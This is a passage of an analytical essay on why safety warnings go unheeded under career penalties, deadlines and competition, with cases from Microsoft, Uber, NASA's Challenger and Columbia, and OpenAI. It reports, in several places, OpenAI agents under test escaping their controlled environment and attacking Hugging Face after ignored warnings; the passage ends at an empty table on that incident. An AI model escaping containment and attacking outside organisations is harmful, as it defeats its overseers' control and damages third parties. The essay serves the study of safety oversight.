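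Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. These refusals could bias the results either way, since people who fared badly may be keener to talk but also more nervous about it. No one compared the interviewees' promotions or pay with those of colleagues who had kept quiet. The interviews show how raising a concern could lead to a penalty and that staff believe it does, but not how large the penalty is.

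Some software engineers outside the big technology companies described deliberate threats, unlike the quieter losses that Sam described. For *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people about ethical concerns at work and interviewed 21 of them. One engineer objected to a feature that would have wrongly denied people flood insurance, and his manager threatened to fire him. A director told another interviewee that his contract protected him from dismissal but that his career in the small world of international aid was "pretty much over".

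The same interviews show why the penalty varies so much between people. Engineers on work visas might have to leave the country if they lost their jobs, and several others mentioned dependants or a lack of savings. A bolder interviewee, who thought a rushed update to hospital software would endanger patients, told his manager to write him up or fire him, and management reconsidered the update. The study does not show how common such outcomes are, because people chose to take part and most of their concerns were about issues such as military use, privacy and advertising.

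A larger and more recent survey, of 421 developers in 2024, has the same gap. IT Brew reported on the research, which came from the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. More than half of the developers regretted the social impact of something they had worked on at their current company, and 74% said they would build a feature that restricted certain human freedoms. The researchers warned that refusing such work could be "career-limiting". But developers may have been willing to build the hypothetical feature as much because they agreed with it as because they feared refusing.

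### Microsoft and the login flaw

Rewards also influence the people who receive a warning. In June 2024 ProPublica published the account of Andrew Harris, a former Microsoft security engineer. Harris said he began investigating a break-in at a technology company in 2016 and then found a serious flaw in a Microsoft program that lets people log on once to use nearly all their work software. An intruder already inside an organisation's own servers could copy a secret key, forge login credentials and enter its cloud services, leaving almost no trace.

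By Harris's account, the Microsoft Security Response Center, which decides which reported flaws need attention, declined to act because an attacker would have to break into those servers first. He then went to the managers of the login products and proposed telling customers to switch off the single logon until Microsoft had a permanent solution. "Everyone violently agreed with me that this is a huge issue," he recalled, but they opposed moving quickly just as strongly.

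Harris said that one product manager gave him several reasons: publicity would alert attackers, and the stopgap would inconvenience the federal government while Microsoft was hoping to win a multibillion-dollar Pentagon contract and remove an advantage over Okta, a rival seller of login software. According to Harris, the manager called it "a business decision, not a technical one".

Harris left in August 2020. Four months later, news broke that Russian state hackers had tampered with updates from the software company SolarWinds to get into other organisations' networks. Once inside, they used the flaw to steal data from several federal agencies, including the one that maintains America's nuclear weapons. Microsoft then advised customers to switch off the single logon, as Harris had suggested three years earlier.

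Microsoft did not dispute the details of his account. A spokesperson said the company's assessment of the flaw had gone through "multiple reviews" and "was aligned with the industry consensus". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had told Congress in 2021 that the attackers had exploited no vulnerability in any Microsoft product. He also said they had used this technique in only 15% of the 60 cases the company had then identified. When a congressman asked in 2024 whether part of his earlier testimony had been wrong, Smith replied that he had not yet read the investigation, according to ProPublica.

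Microsoft's claim about the consensus has some support. Staff at CyberArk, a security firm that found the same flaw, described it to about ten researchers from various companies in 2017, and the researchers were dismissive. Harris clearly did raise the flaw, since three former colleagues remembered his complaints from the time and a New York police official confirmed that Harris had warned him about it. The evidence for the business reasons is mainly Harris's own word, and he now works for a competitor. But his former supervisor did say that the race to dominate new markets drove the product teams' decisions.

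ProPublica reported no penalty against Harris. He kept raising the flaw for years and left out of frustration. But former members of the response center said that Microsoft paid product managers for releasing new features that brought in revenue. A manager who adopted his stopgap would have made a popular product less convenient and put a sale at risk, and would have received no credit for preventing a breach. Rewards like these reduce the chance, in the engineer's calculation, that raising a concern will change the outcome.

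### Computing power and reorganisation at OpenAI

Safety teams face the same competition for resources at companies that build AI. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team never received this and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. Jan Leike, the team's co-leader, also complained of a shortage of it when he resigned that month. OpenAI disbanded the team and told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply into its wider research.

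The promise was hard to check because it covered four years and the team lasted less than one. A low total in the first year did not prove that OpenAI had broken it. Nothing in these reports suggests that executives withheld chips because team members had raised objections. Product teams wanted the same chips and could probably show sooner how they would use them.

OpenAI has also reorganised its Preparedness team. The Information reported in 2024 that the company had moved Aleksander Mądry, who set up the team, to other research. OpenAI told staff that this was a "bigger role", while a person who saw the announcement thought the role looked much less prominent. Both descriptions could be accurate, because someone can gain responsibility within research and still lose influence over what the company releases.

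In August 2026, OpenAI folded its team preparing for catastrophic AI risks into other groups and made different teams responsible for cybersecurity and for biological risks, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, which drew on the Financial Times. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that its technology now needed "more robust" safeguards and that the change would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". OpenAI made the change as it prepared to sell shares to the public, and soon after it disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their controlled environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. The timing is grounds for suspicion but doesn't establish OpenAI's motive.

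Integrating safety staff with developers could help. The ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had their best experiences when they joined a project early, while its design could still change. Staff who sit with developers are also harder to overlook than a separate team. When the researchers asked ten product managers at large technology companies about ethics teams, only one of the six who replied had heard of such a team at their own company.

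The multitask argument supports the opposite conclusion, because placing safety staff in a group that builds models may put measured and unmeasured work back into the same job, or under the same manager. If that manager's promotion depends on releases, he may keep giving his safety specialists more urgent work, without any ill intent. Reorganisation can also break the personal relationships that people without formal authority rely on. James, the intern, had three bosses in three months.

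Whether OpenAI's safety staff lost standing therefore depends on details the company has not made public, such as who now writes their performance reviews and whether they still control any computing power. The Financial Times quoted one source who described "a bubbling sense of anxiety" among staff about whether the company was focused enough. That is a sign of poor morale, but it is not evidence of how a particular safety concern would be handled under the new arrangement.

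### Companies that reward caution

Companies have reason to reward more than speed, because accidents are expensive. One engineer told Widder and colleagues about reporting a bug in safety software for construction cranes. The company welcomed the report, investigated and found a data-entry error. After its own security failures, Microsoft said in *Security above all else* (2024) that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress towards security goals. Three months later, in a memo that GeekWire published, it added security to every employee's performance review and told staff to "speak up". An engineer there who holds back a release to fix a flaw should now be able to cite that in her performance review.

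These examples are evidence against the idea that technology companies always penalise caution. But both companies acted after things had gone wrong. The crane company was nervous after several highly publicised accidents. Microsoft had suffered a series of breaches, and a federal review board had called its security culture "inadequate". Smaller incidents may also teach AI companies to value caution, but nobody wants them to learn about a catastrophic risk this way.

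The effect may also fade. Bill Gates told Microsoft staff in 2002 to choose security over new features, and former employees told ProPublica that the product divisions became more responsive for a time, before the security team's influence declined again. Part of the reason may be that customers and the public bear much of the damage from security flaws. Microsoft's share price rose by 106% between the disclosure of the SolarWinds attack and June 2024, largely because of its cloud and AI businesses. It might have risen further without the attack, but a manager would be unlikely to conclude from that figure that the flaw had ruined the company.

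Even a sincere attempt to reward safety can run into the multitask problem. Microsoft's 2024 goals included phishing-resistant login for 100% of user accounts and a complete inventory of its software, which are both worthwhile and easy to count. A strange flaw like the one Harris found would not appear on such a list until somebody reported it, and an employee under pressure could meet every target without looking for one. Microsoft also did not specify how much the new review item would affect bonuses. The problem seems to extend beyond Microsoft. *Software security is your highest priority. Do your developers know that?* (Ryan, Roedig and Stol, 2026) drew on a global survey of programmers' workplaces and found gaps in practice, culture and training. It also noted that organisations may claim to put security first without supporting it.

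Rewards for caution also tend to go to people who turn out to be right. The evaluation engineer has to decide on Friday whether to speak, but she will not know for another week whether the scoring script was at fault, so the chance of a reward does little to encourage her. To change her decision, the company would have to give her credit for raising the result even if it proves to be a false alarm.

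## How deadlines and competition leave no time for a concern

A deadline can stop an employee from pursuing a concern even when raising it would not harm her career. Suppose the evaluation engineer's company protects her promotion by promising her full credit for reporting the three failures, even if the scoring script is to blame, and she believes the promise. On Friday she still has only four days until the launch, and the check takes seven.

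### What changes as the launch approaches

A tight schedule first reduces checking. Someone with a dozen tests to finish by Monday has little reason to repeat one that the model has already passed. When an odd result turns up, a tired team may accept the first harmless explanation. Here, the team could blame the script because of its two earlier mistakes.

The approaching date also raises the threshold for what counts as serious. Suppose, with invented figures, that each day of delay costs the company $1 million and that the flaw, if real, would allow $50 million of damage unless the seven-day check caught it. The check is worth doing if the chance of a real flaw, multiplied by $50 million, is greater than the cost of the delay. That makes the timing of her discovery very important:

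| Days left when she finds the failures | Delay the check would cause | Chance of a real flaw needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | None | Any chance at all |
| 4 | 3 days | More than 6% |
| 1 | 6 days | More than 12% |

The evidence is the same in every row of the table. A manager who demands stronger evidence on the last day before a deadline isn't necessarily reckless, since delays do cost money. But the company chose the deadline, and part of the cost exists only because it announced the date to customers or booked a launch event.

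Someone who can stop a launch also has to read the test results, but these people are likely to be very busy just before it. If the plan leaves no days between the last test and the release, they have no time to discuss what the test found. An engineer might send her results to a director who would take them seriously but doesn't open the file until after the release.

A fixed launch date also turns every finding into a request for delay. If the schedule had a spare week, an employee who found 3 failures in 40 attempts could report them as information and let other people decide what to do. Without that week, telling her manager about the failures amounts to telling him not to launch on Tuesday, which is much harder to say.

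### An experiment on people in a hurry

Psychologists have tested whether hurry alone makes people less likely to act. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) studied 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary who had to walk to the building next door to record a short talk. An assistant told some students that they were already late, others to go straight over, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. The researchers had arranged for a man to slump in a doorway on the route, and he coughed twice and groaned as each student passed.

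Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered some help, even if only by telling someone else about the man. So did 45% of those who were on time and 10% of those who were late. Some of the students were on their way to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help an injured stranger. Of these, 53% helped, compared with 29% of those with a different topic, but the difference was not statistically significant.

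The groups were very small. The percentages correspond to 5 of the 8 least hurried students, 10 of the 22 in the middle group and 1 of the 10 late students, so one more helper among the late students would have doubled their rate. The middle group was larger because of a mistake in the random assignment. The experiment is decent evidence that hurry reduces helping, but poor evidence of the size of the effect.

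None of the students risked a promotion by stopping, so the experiment helps separate the effect of time pressure from that of reward. In interviews afterwards, almost all the hurried students said the man might have needed help, but many had apparently not realised this as they walked past. Darley and Batson concluded that time pressure had kept these students from seeing the encounter as "an occasion for an ethical decision". Others seemed anxious when they arrived and had probably decided not to stop. Darley and Batson thought these students were not callous but torn between the man and the experimenter, who was depending on them to arrive.

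Before a launch, one engineer might glance at a strange log and never think of it as a safety matter. Another might recognize the problem but not raise it because colleagues are waiting for her to sign off the test. A promise of protection from retaliation would not help either of them.

Nobody seems to have repeated the seminary experiment directly, and research on related questions is mixed. *Nonzero-Sum Time Perception Is Associated with Greater Willingness to Help* cites several earlier studies suggesting that people help less when short of time. But in *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making*, an experiment with 120 participants, people chose to help more often under high time pressure than under moderate pressure or none. After earlier studies produced conflicting results on whether quick decisions make people more generous, the *Registered Replication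 Report* (2017) combined 21 studies of a game in which players gave money to a common project. An engineer before a launch is more like a student who is late for an appointment than a player who must answer quickly.

### How haste leads to more haste

In *The speed trap*, Perlow, Okhuysen and Repenning (2002) argued from a 19-month study of an internet start-up that fast decisions can create the need for still faster ones. Time pressure may therefore continue after a launch. If an AI company releases one model early, for example, customers and investors might expect the next one just as soon. The hasty decisions behind the first release might also cause faults that need urgent repair, leaving staff even less time to think about the second. Because the study covered only one start-up, it does not show how common this pattern is.

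Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, studied why companies struggle to keep up work that prevents problems. Under pressure for quick results, people work harder and put off maintenance, training and improvement. Their tools and skills deteriorate, so performance falls, and managers respond by demanding still more effort. The theory began in manufacturing, and *The Capability Trap* applies it to other cases, including American health care and the fatal collapse of a road bridge in Minnesota.

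The trap is hard to see from inside because neglect pays off at first. Imagine a test team that works 40 hours a week and can run one safety test an hour. It normally spends 30 hours on tests and 10 on looking after its scripts. If it drops the upkeep, it has 40 hours for tests, but suppose that each week of neglect makes it 5% slower:

| Week | Tests with upkeep | Tests without upkeep |
|---|---|---|
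| 1 | 30 | 40 |
| 4 | 30 | 34 |
| 7 | 30 | 29 |
| 13 | 30 | 22 |

A manager who reviewed the change after a month would conclude that it had worked, because the team doesn't fall behind its old weekly rate until week 7, and its total doesn't fall behind until week 13. By then the manager may blame the slowdown on something else, such as a more complicated model.

Neglect also makes it harder to raise a concern. The engineer needs a week to investigate partly because nobody can trust the scoring script. If someone had repaired it properly after its earlier errors, she might be able to confirm the flaw in an afternoon without asking for a delay.

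### Uber's self-driving cars

Uber was testing self-driving cars against a target date when one of them was involved in a fatal crash in 2018. The company had planned to launch a self-driving car service in Arizona by December of that year, according to Fortune (2018), and its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, was due to visit Phoenix in April to check on progress.

On 13 March Robbie Miller, a manager in the self-driving unit's testing operations, emailed seven executives and lawyers, including the head of the unit. He warned that the software was dangerous and that the backup drivers, who were supposed to take over in an emergency, lacked proper training, according to The Information, which published the email. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) quotes Miller as writing, "A car was damaged nearly every other day in February."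 He also complained that senior managers left incident records unreviewed for days or even weeks, according to the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. In one of those incidents, a car drove along the pavement. Miller recommended cutting the fleet by up to 85% and stopping tests after every accident.

Five days after the email, one of the cars killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber said an internal safety review had also included the information in Miller's email, and that it would return to public roads only after making key safety improvements.

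The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gave the probable cause as the backup driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by a television show streaming on her phone. The report also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to address people's tendency to stop paying attention to automated systems. It traced all three to an "inadequate safety culture".

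Several of the findings support Miller's complaints. The unit had no safety division and no manager who worked only on safety, so the head of operations also managed safety. Managers rarely checked the video from inside the cars. Company policy was to dismiss drivers who used a phone while driving, but of the 18 caught breaking the phone policy in the 11 months to February 2018, Uber dismissed nine and retrained the rest. In late 2017 it also removed the second person from each car. Uber told investigators that new equipment had simplified the work and that the change let it run more test cars.

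Accounts differ on why Uber's self-driving unit turned off emergency braking features. Employees told Business Insider that it did so partly to impress Khosrowshahi on his planned ride. Uber and Volvo, which made the cars, gave the NTSB technical reasons for disabling Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, they said, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. These accounts may concern different functions, since Uber's own system also delayed hard braking for a second to avoid reacting to false alarms. Volvo's simulations suggested that its system would have avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement. Uber got the two systems to work together after the crash, so more time could have solved the problem, but that doesn't prove that Uber left it unsolved because of the planned ride.

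Miller spoke up, so the case is better evidence about the lack of time for review than about fear. Five days is not long to answer a wide-ranging email, although the unit could have paused its cars while it considered the email. The NTSB findings do not mention the planned launch, and a company with no deadline could also neglect to supervise its drivers. Still, Uber's haste saved it no time, because it closed its Tempe operation in May 2018 and did not resume testing on public roads until December. It then limited its cars to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles an hour. By then it had put a second person back in each car and allowed any employee in the unit to request a halt to testing over a safety concern.

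### Shorter safety tests at OpenAI

AI companies have also faced complaints that they rushed safety tests to meet launch dates, although most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI and comes from anonymous staff. In spring 2024 OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-4o, its first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. Three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post, in a story carried by the Sun Journal, that some safety staff felt pressure to rush the tests to meet the May launch date the company's leaders had set. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the testing began, and testers then fitted the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees.

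The staff who complained mostly expected GPT-4o to pass. They objected that the company was treating the tests as an afterthought. A party planned in advance suggests that nobody expected the results to change the launch date.

OpenAI disputed that it had cut corners. A member of its preparedness team said that a week had been long enough for the tests, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and that the team had decided not to do it that way again. The team had held practice runs and arranged for testers in several cities to be ready. In April, it had also agreed with company leaders that if the new version produced alarming results, OpenAI would launch an earlier one that the team had already tested. The company promised to allow more time in future.

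The fallback plan was a sensible way to handle the fixed date, since it let a tester report a serious flaw without cancelling the launch. It would have worked less well for an ambiguous result like the engineer's, because somebody would first have had to decide whether 3 failures in 40 were alarming, and the team had already warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be limited time to analyse the results.

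A year later the Financial Times reported that testing had become even shorter. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reported that testers had six months to examine GPT-4 but only days for the newer o3, and that people involved described less thorough tests and too few resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which drew on the same report, quoted a current tester as saying "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". Asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework.

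The number of days spent on testing is a crude measure of how well a company has tested a model. Automated tests can make thousands of attempts overnight, and people who have tested similar models know where to look, so a fall from six months to a week could exaggerate how much testing has suffered. But automation does less to speed up understanding a strange result, and the testers complained about thoroughness as well as time.

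The latest evidence comes from The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story from September. It reported that two employees had warned top executives about the security of the tests months before OpenAI's models escaped from testing and attacked other organisations, including Hugging Face. The executives told them that the tests needed to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. OpenAI said that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on the issues people reported. If the account is accurate, it is stronger evidence than the earlier reports that executives can set aside a concern to meet a deadline, because these executives gave the schedule as their reason.

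### The race between companies

People who defend tight schedules often point to competitors. According to The Decoder, sources said that OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep pace with companies such as Meta, Google and xAI. In the race argument, each company would slow down if the others did, but none will do so alone, because a company that did would lose customers, investors and talented staff while the danger from its rivals' models remained.

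A small game makes the argument precise. Two companies each decide whether to launch now or wait a month for more tests. These invented numbers show how good each outcome is for the first company, and its rival's position is the same:

| | Rival waits | Rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| **Company waits** | 4 | 0 |
| **Company launches** | 3 | 2 |

If the rival waits, the company does better by waiting too, because waiting is worth 4 and launching is worth 3. If the rival launches, the company does better by launching, because launching is worth 2 and waiting is worth 0. Both companies would prefer that both wait, but they can get stuck with both launching. If q is the probability that the rival waits, waiting is worth 4q and launching is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), so the company should wait only if q is greater than two-thirds.

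More competitors make waiting harder. Suppose a company has five rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of waiting, and a launch by any one of them is enough to spoil the benefit of waiting. The chance that all five wait is only 59%, so the company launches even though it trusts each rival fairly well.

In this game, trust is enough. If the companies could see that everyone was waiting, none would want to launch first. But suppose launching first is worth 5 instead of 3. Each company then does better by launching, no matter what its rival does. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and trust no longer solves it, so the companies would need an enforceable rule. Much of the disagreement over whether AI companies can slow down voluntarily is about which of these games they are in, and outsiders can't easily measure how much the companies value being first.

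The race argument also affects the engineer's decision. If she believes that a rival will release an equally dangerous model next week, delaying her company's launch seems to protect nobody, and her manager may sincerely tell her so. But the risk of falling months behind is a weak reason to refuse her a one-week delay, particularly if the flaw is specific to her company's model. The manager's best reply is that other staff are asking too, and twenty such delays in a year, one after another, would add up to nearly five months.

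Companies sometimes slow down without waiting for everyone else. OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 to strengthen its security, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, and Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models. But OpenAI announced its delay after a series of security incidents, and a day after a US senator had demanded information from both companies. Launching on schedule had become less attractive, which would mean a lower number for launching in the game.

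Some people inside the companies seem to want a slower race. The sources who spoke to Mills about OpenAI and Anthropic said the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. But they don't set launch dates, and executives who share their fears still have to guess what other executives will do. An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, said the field needed "stronger, shared standards" for building and securing the environments where companies test models. If every company had to meet such standards, each could spend time on security without worrying that its rivals were skipping it.

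### When releasing quickly makes products safer

Software engineers have good reason to doubt that speed and safety are opposites. In *Accelerate* (2018), Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim found in surveys of thousands of software professionals that teams that released more often also tended to have fewer failed changes and to recover from failures faster. Small changes are easier to test, and when one breaks something, the team can find the cause more easily and usually reverse the change. The surveys cannot rule out that skilled teams are simply better at both.

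Frequent releases may also make concerns easier to raise. If a team updates its product every day, an engineer who holds back a doubtful change delays it by only a day and doesn't disrupt a planned launch. By this reasoning, concerns are hardest to raise before a large, rare launch on a fixed date, because so much depends on it. A company could therefore release software often and still leave plenty of time for concerns.

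However, a new AI model is rarely a small change, because training can alter thousands of behaviours at once, and testers may not know which ones. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that other people have downloaded, or undo an attack that someone has already carried out with a model's help. Releasing more often doesn't make each release safer if the company gives testers less time for each one.

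OpenAI and others also argue for gradual release, in which a company releases weaker or limited versions first and learns from how people use them. Real users try things that no tester thought of, and governments and other institutions get time to adapt before more powerful models arrive. Withholding a model until it seems perfect could mean discovering its faults later, when they would do more harm. Gradual release can also let a worried employee ask for less than a full delay. OpenAI initially held back some of GPT-4o's multimedia features to continue its safety work, according to its spokesperson. The evaluation engineer could propose launching on Tuesday with the model's software tools switched off, since the attacks occurred only when the model could use them.

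Gradual release works best for harms that are small, visible and reversible. A company can learn from a thousand rude answers, but it may not notice a user getting help with a biological weapon, and the first such case could be a disaster. Gradual release also does nothing about dangers that arise before release. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, so OpenAI's own staff were best placed to notice the danger in time.

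## When a warning is noticed but nobody with authority acts

One team at OpenAI noticed forbidden behaviour more than six weeks before the company's models broke into Hugging Face. An automated alert followed a month later, but the testing continued. Engineers at a NASA contractor also gave a warning in 1986, the night before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart. Investigators later questioned the engineers and managers involved, so the Challenger case is far better documented than any at an AI company. It also suggests how people who are neither frightened nor reckless can overlook a visible danger.

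### How a danger becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the disaster in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She described the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept repeated departures from a standard because nothing bad has happened yet.

At NASA the standard concerned the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of the shuttle's two booster rockets. Hot gas was never supposed to reach them, but on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, it eroded one. Vaughan found that engineers and managers went through the same sequence again and again:

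1. They found a sign of danger, such as an eroded ring.
2. They formally acknowledged that the risk was greater than they had thought.
3. They studied the evidence.
4. They decided that the risk was acceptable and recorded the decision.
5. The shuttle flew and came back safely.

Damage that was alarming the first time counted as within past experience the next time. In 1985, after some of the worst damage so far, NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of the O-rings. The manager responsible for the boosters then waived it for six flights in a row.

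At the third step, the engineers ran tests which suggested that a ring could lose about three times as much material as it had lost in flight and still seal the joint. Some people at NASA described this as a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission that investigated the disaster, objected that the rings were not designed to erode at all. He argued that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

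A run of successes is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The shuttle programme had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger's last flight. If every flight had carried a 4% risk of disaster, the chance of such a run would still have been 0.96^24, or about 38%. With a 10% risk, it would have been about 8%.

The evaluation engineer's team may be starting to do the same. It has twice traced an odd result to the scoring script, correctly both times. A third odd result now looks like a familiar nuisance, although the earlier two are not evidence of whether this model has a flaw.

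One difficulty with Vaughan's idea is that people mostly apply it after an accident. Every complicated machine has faults that its operators have learned to live with, and most of these faults never hurt anyone. The idea is more useful before an accident if it prompts people to make the narrower check of whether a team relaxed its standard because it had learned something new about the danger or only because the last attempt went well.

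### The evening before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters predicted an unusually cold morning in Florida for the next day's space shuttle launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, expected the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints to be about −2°C at launch. On the coldest earlier flight they had been about 12°C, and more soot had leaked through the joints than on any other flight. Cold rubber is stiffer and slower to fill a gap, so the engineers feared that the seals would fail.

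That evening 34 people at three sites joined a conference call. Thiokol's engineers presented their charts, and Robert Lund, the company's vice-president of engineering, recommended not launching below 12°C.

NASA's managers attacked the recommendation. George Hardy said he was "appalled" by it, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, pointed out that the data were inconsistent. He also objected to a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, asking, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?"

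Thiokol then asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Two of its engineers argued their case again, Roger Boisjoly with photographs of the soot and Arnold Thompson with a sketch of the joint. They stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision, and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers present then agreed to recommend a launch, without polling the engineers.

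When the call resumed, Thiokol told NASA that its evidence about temperature was inconclusive and that the launch could go ahead. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had refused to sign the new recommendation, so an executive in Utah signed and faxed it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

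The officials who made the final decision to launch didn't know that Thiokol had first advised against it. Mulloy and his colleagues considered the matter settled at their level, and NASA's procedures didn't clearly require them to report an objection that the contractor had withdrawn.

### Who had to prove what

The burden of proof determines who must show what before a launch or release. Boisjoly told the commission that contractors normally had to show that they were ready to fly. That night, he said, the engineers had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Lund described the same reversal in his testimony: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work."

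They could not prove it partly because they had compared the wrong flights. The discussion concentrated on flights with damaged rings. One of these had been the coldest and another had been among the warmest, at about 24°C, so temperature did not seem to matter much. The undamaged flights would have changed the picture. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 earlier flights:

| Temperature at the joints | Flights | Flights with damaged O-rings in those joints |
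|---|---|---|
| Below 18°C | 4 | 4 |
| 18°C or above | 19 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was (7 × 6 × 5 × 4)/(23 × 22 × 21 × 20), or about 0.4%. This figure slightly overstates the evidence that temperature mattered, because nobody had chosen the 18°C dividing line in advance.

The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley later used these flights to estimate the risk properly. In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), they estimated that a catastrophic O-ring failure had at least a 13% chance of happening at the launch temperature, compared with about 2% if NASA had waited for a day at 16°C. The 13% figure is rough because no earlier flight had been nearly as cold.

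A 13% chance of disaster is far from proof that a rocket will fail or that it is safe. On the same evidence, the shuttle flies if the engineers must prove danger and stays on the ground if the managers must prove safety. Most early warnings are in this middle range. The evaluation engineer might think there is a 30% chance that her three failures reflect a real flaw, so the decision to launch the model on Tuesday depends almost entirely on whether her company requires proof that it is dangerous or proof that it is safe.

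Thiokol's engineers also had only one evening to prove their case. They could not run new tests on cold rubber before morning, so they had to rely on data that had already failed to persuade people.

A company that literally required the people who want to launch to prove safety would never release anything, because nobody can prove that a rocket or an AI model is completely safe. In practice, someone has to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and what evidence would meet that standard. A standard agreed months earlier is also harder to relax the night before a launch.

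### Did the managers know?

Many people believe that the managers who approved the Challenger launch knew the danger and gambled, and the presidential commission's findings partly support this. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position and recommended the launch at NASA's urging, against the views of its own engineers, "to accommodate a major customer". NASA was trying to fly far more often than it ever had, and Thiokol was negotiating a new contract while NASA considered a second supplier.

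Vaughan also suspected misconduct at first, but she came to believe that the managers had mostly followed the rules. NASA's reviews were always adversarial, and people there expected numbers. Boisjoly admitted that he had none for the effect of the cold and could say only that it was "away from goodness". He felt the questioning was pressure to launch, while Mulloy, in Vaughan's account, saw it as the usual response to a weakly supported claim.

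Unlike the gambling story, her account also explains that Thiokol's own engineers had helped classify the eroded joints as an acceptable risk on earlier flights. In January 1986 they were trying to overturn, in one evening, a conclusion their own analyses had contributed to. And a manager who expected the boosters to fail had little reason to launch, because a delay of a day or two would have done much less harm than a televised disaster.

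But her account works less well for the half-hour in which Thiokol's managers changed their minds. They learned nothing new about O-rings in that time, only that their customer was unhappy. They may have sincerely persuaded themselves that the launch was safe, but it is hard to believe they would have done so if NASA had accepted their first answer. So normalisation probably explains why the warning seemed weak, and commercial pressure helps explain why Thiokol withdrew it.

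Fear is less prominent in both versions. Boisjoly and Thompson argued with their bosses' bosses until they ran out of things to say. Boisjoly kept quiet at the end of the call because he thought the decision was management's once he had given his opinion. His reason is closer to the unwritten rules about hierarchy that Detert and Edmondson found in a high-tech company than to a fear of dismissal.

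The two accounts also imply different remedies. If reckless managers caused the disaster, NASA could prevent another by replacing them, but if Vaughan was right, their replacements would eventually make the same mistake.

### Columbia

NASA changed its managers and procedures after Challenger. Seventeen years later, on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia and struck its left wing about 82 seconds after launch. Columbia came apart on re-entry on 1 February, and again all seven people on board died.

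The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, found that the pattern had returned. NASA's design rules required that the tank shed no debris, but foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 flights with pictures. Because all those shuttles had landed safely, NASA gradually came to treat foam loss as a maintenance problem to fix between flights.

The burden of proof had also been reversed. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked in three separate ways for the military to photograph the wing. Managers declined to pursue the pictures because nobody had established a firm need for them, but the engineers needed the pictures to show that the damage was dangerous. In the board's words, the engineers were in "the unusual position of having to prove that the situation was unsafe".

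Columbia offers clearer evidence of silence than Challenger does. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, wrote an email calling the refusal to seek pictures wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it to the managers because, he told investigators, he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. Some managers also believed that nothing could be done about a damaged wing in orbit, which made the question seem less urgent. The investigation board later judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had understood the damage early enough.

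Vaughan helped the board, so its report is not fully independent support for her theory. But the foam figures and Rocha's email do not depend on her interpretation, and the managers in 2003 were mostly different people from those in 1986.

### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a long technical report and a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), about how it handled the warnings before the Hugging Face attack. Both concern AI agents, copies of a model that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, and had tried to isolate them from the internet and from one another.

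| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
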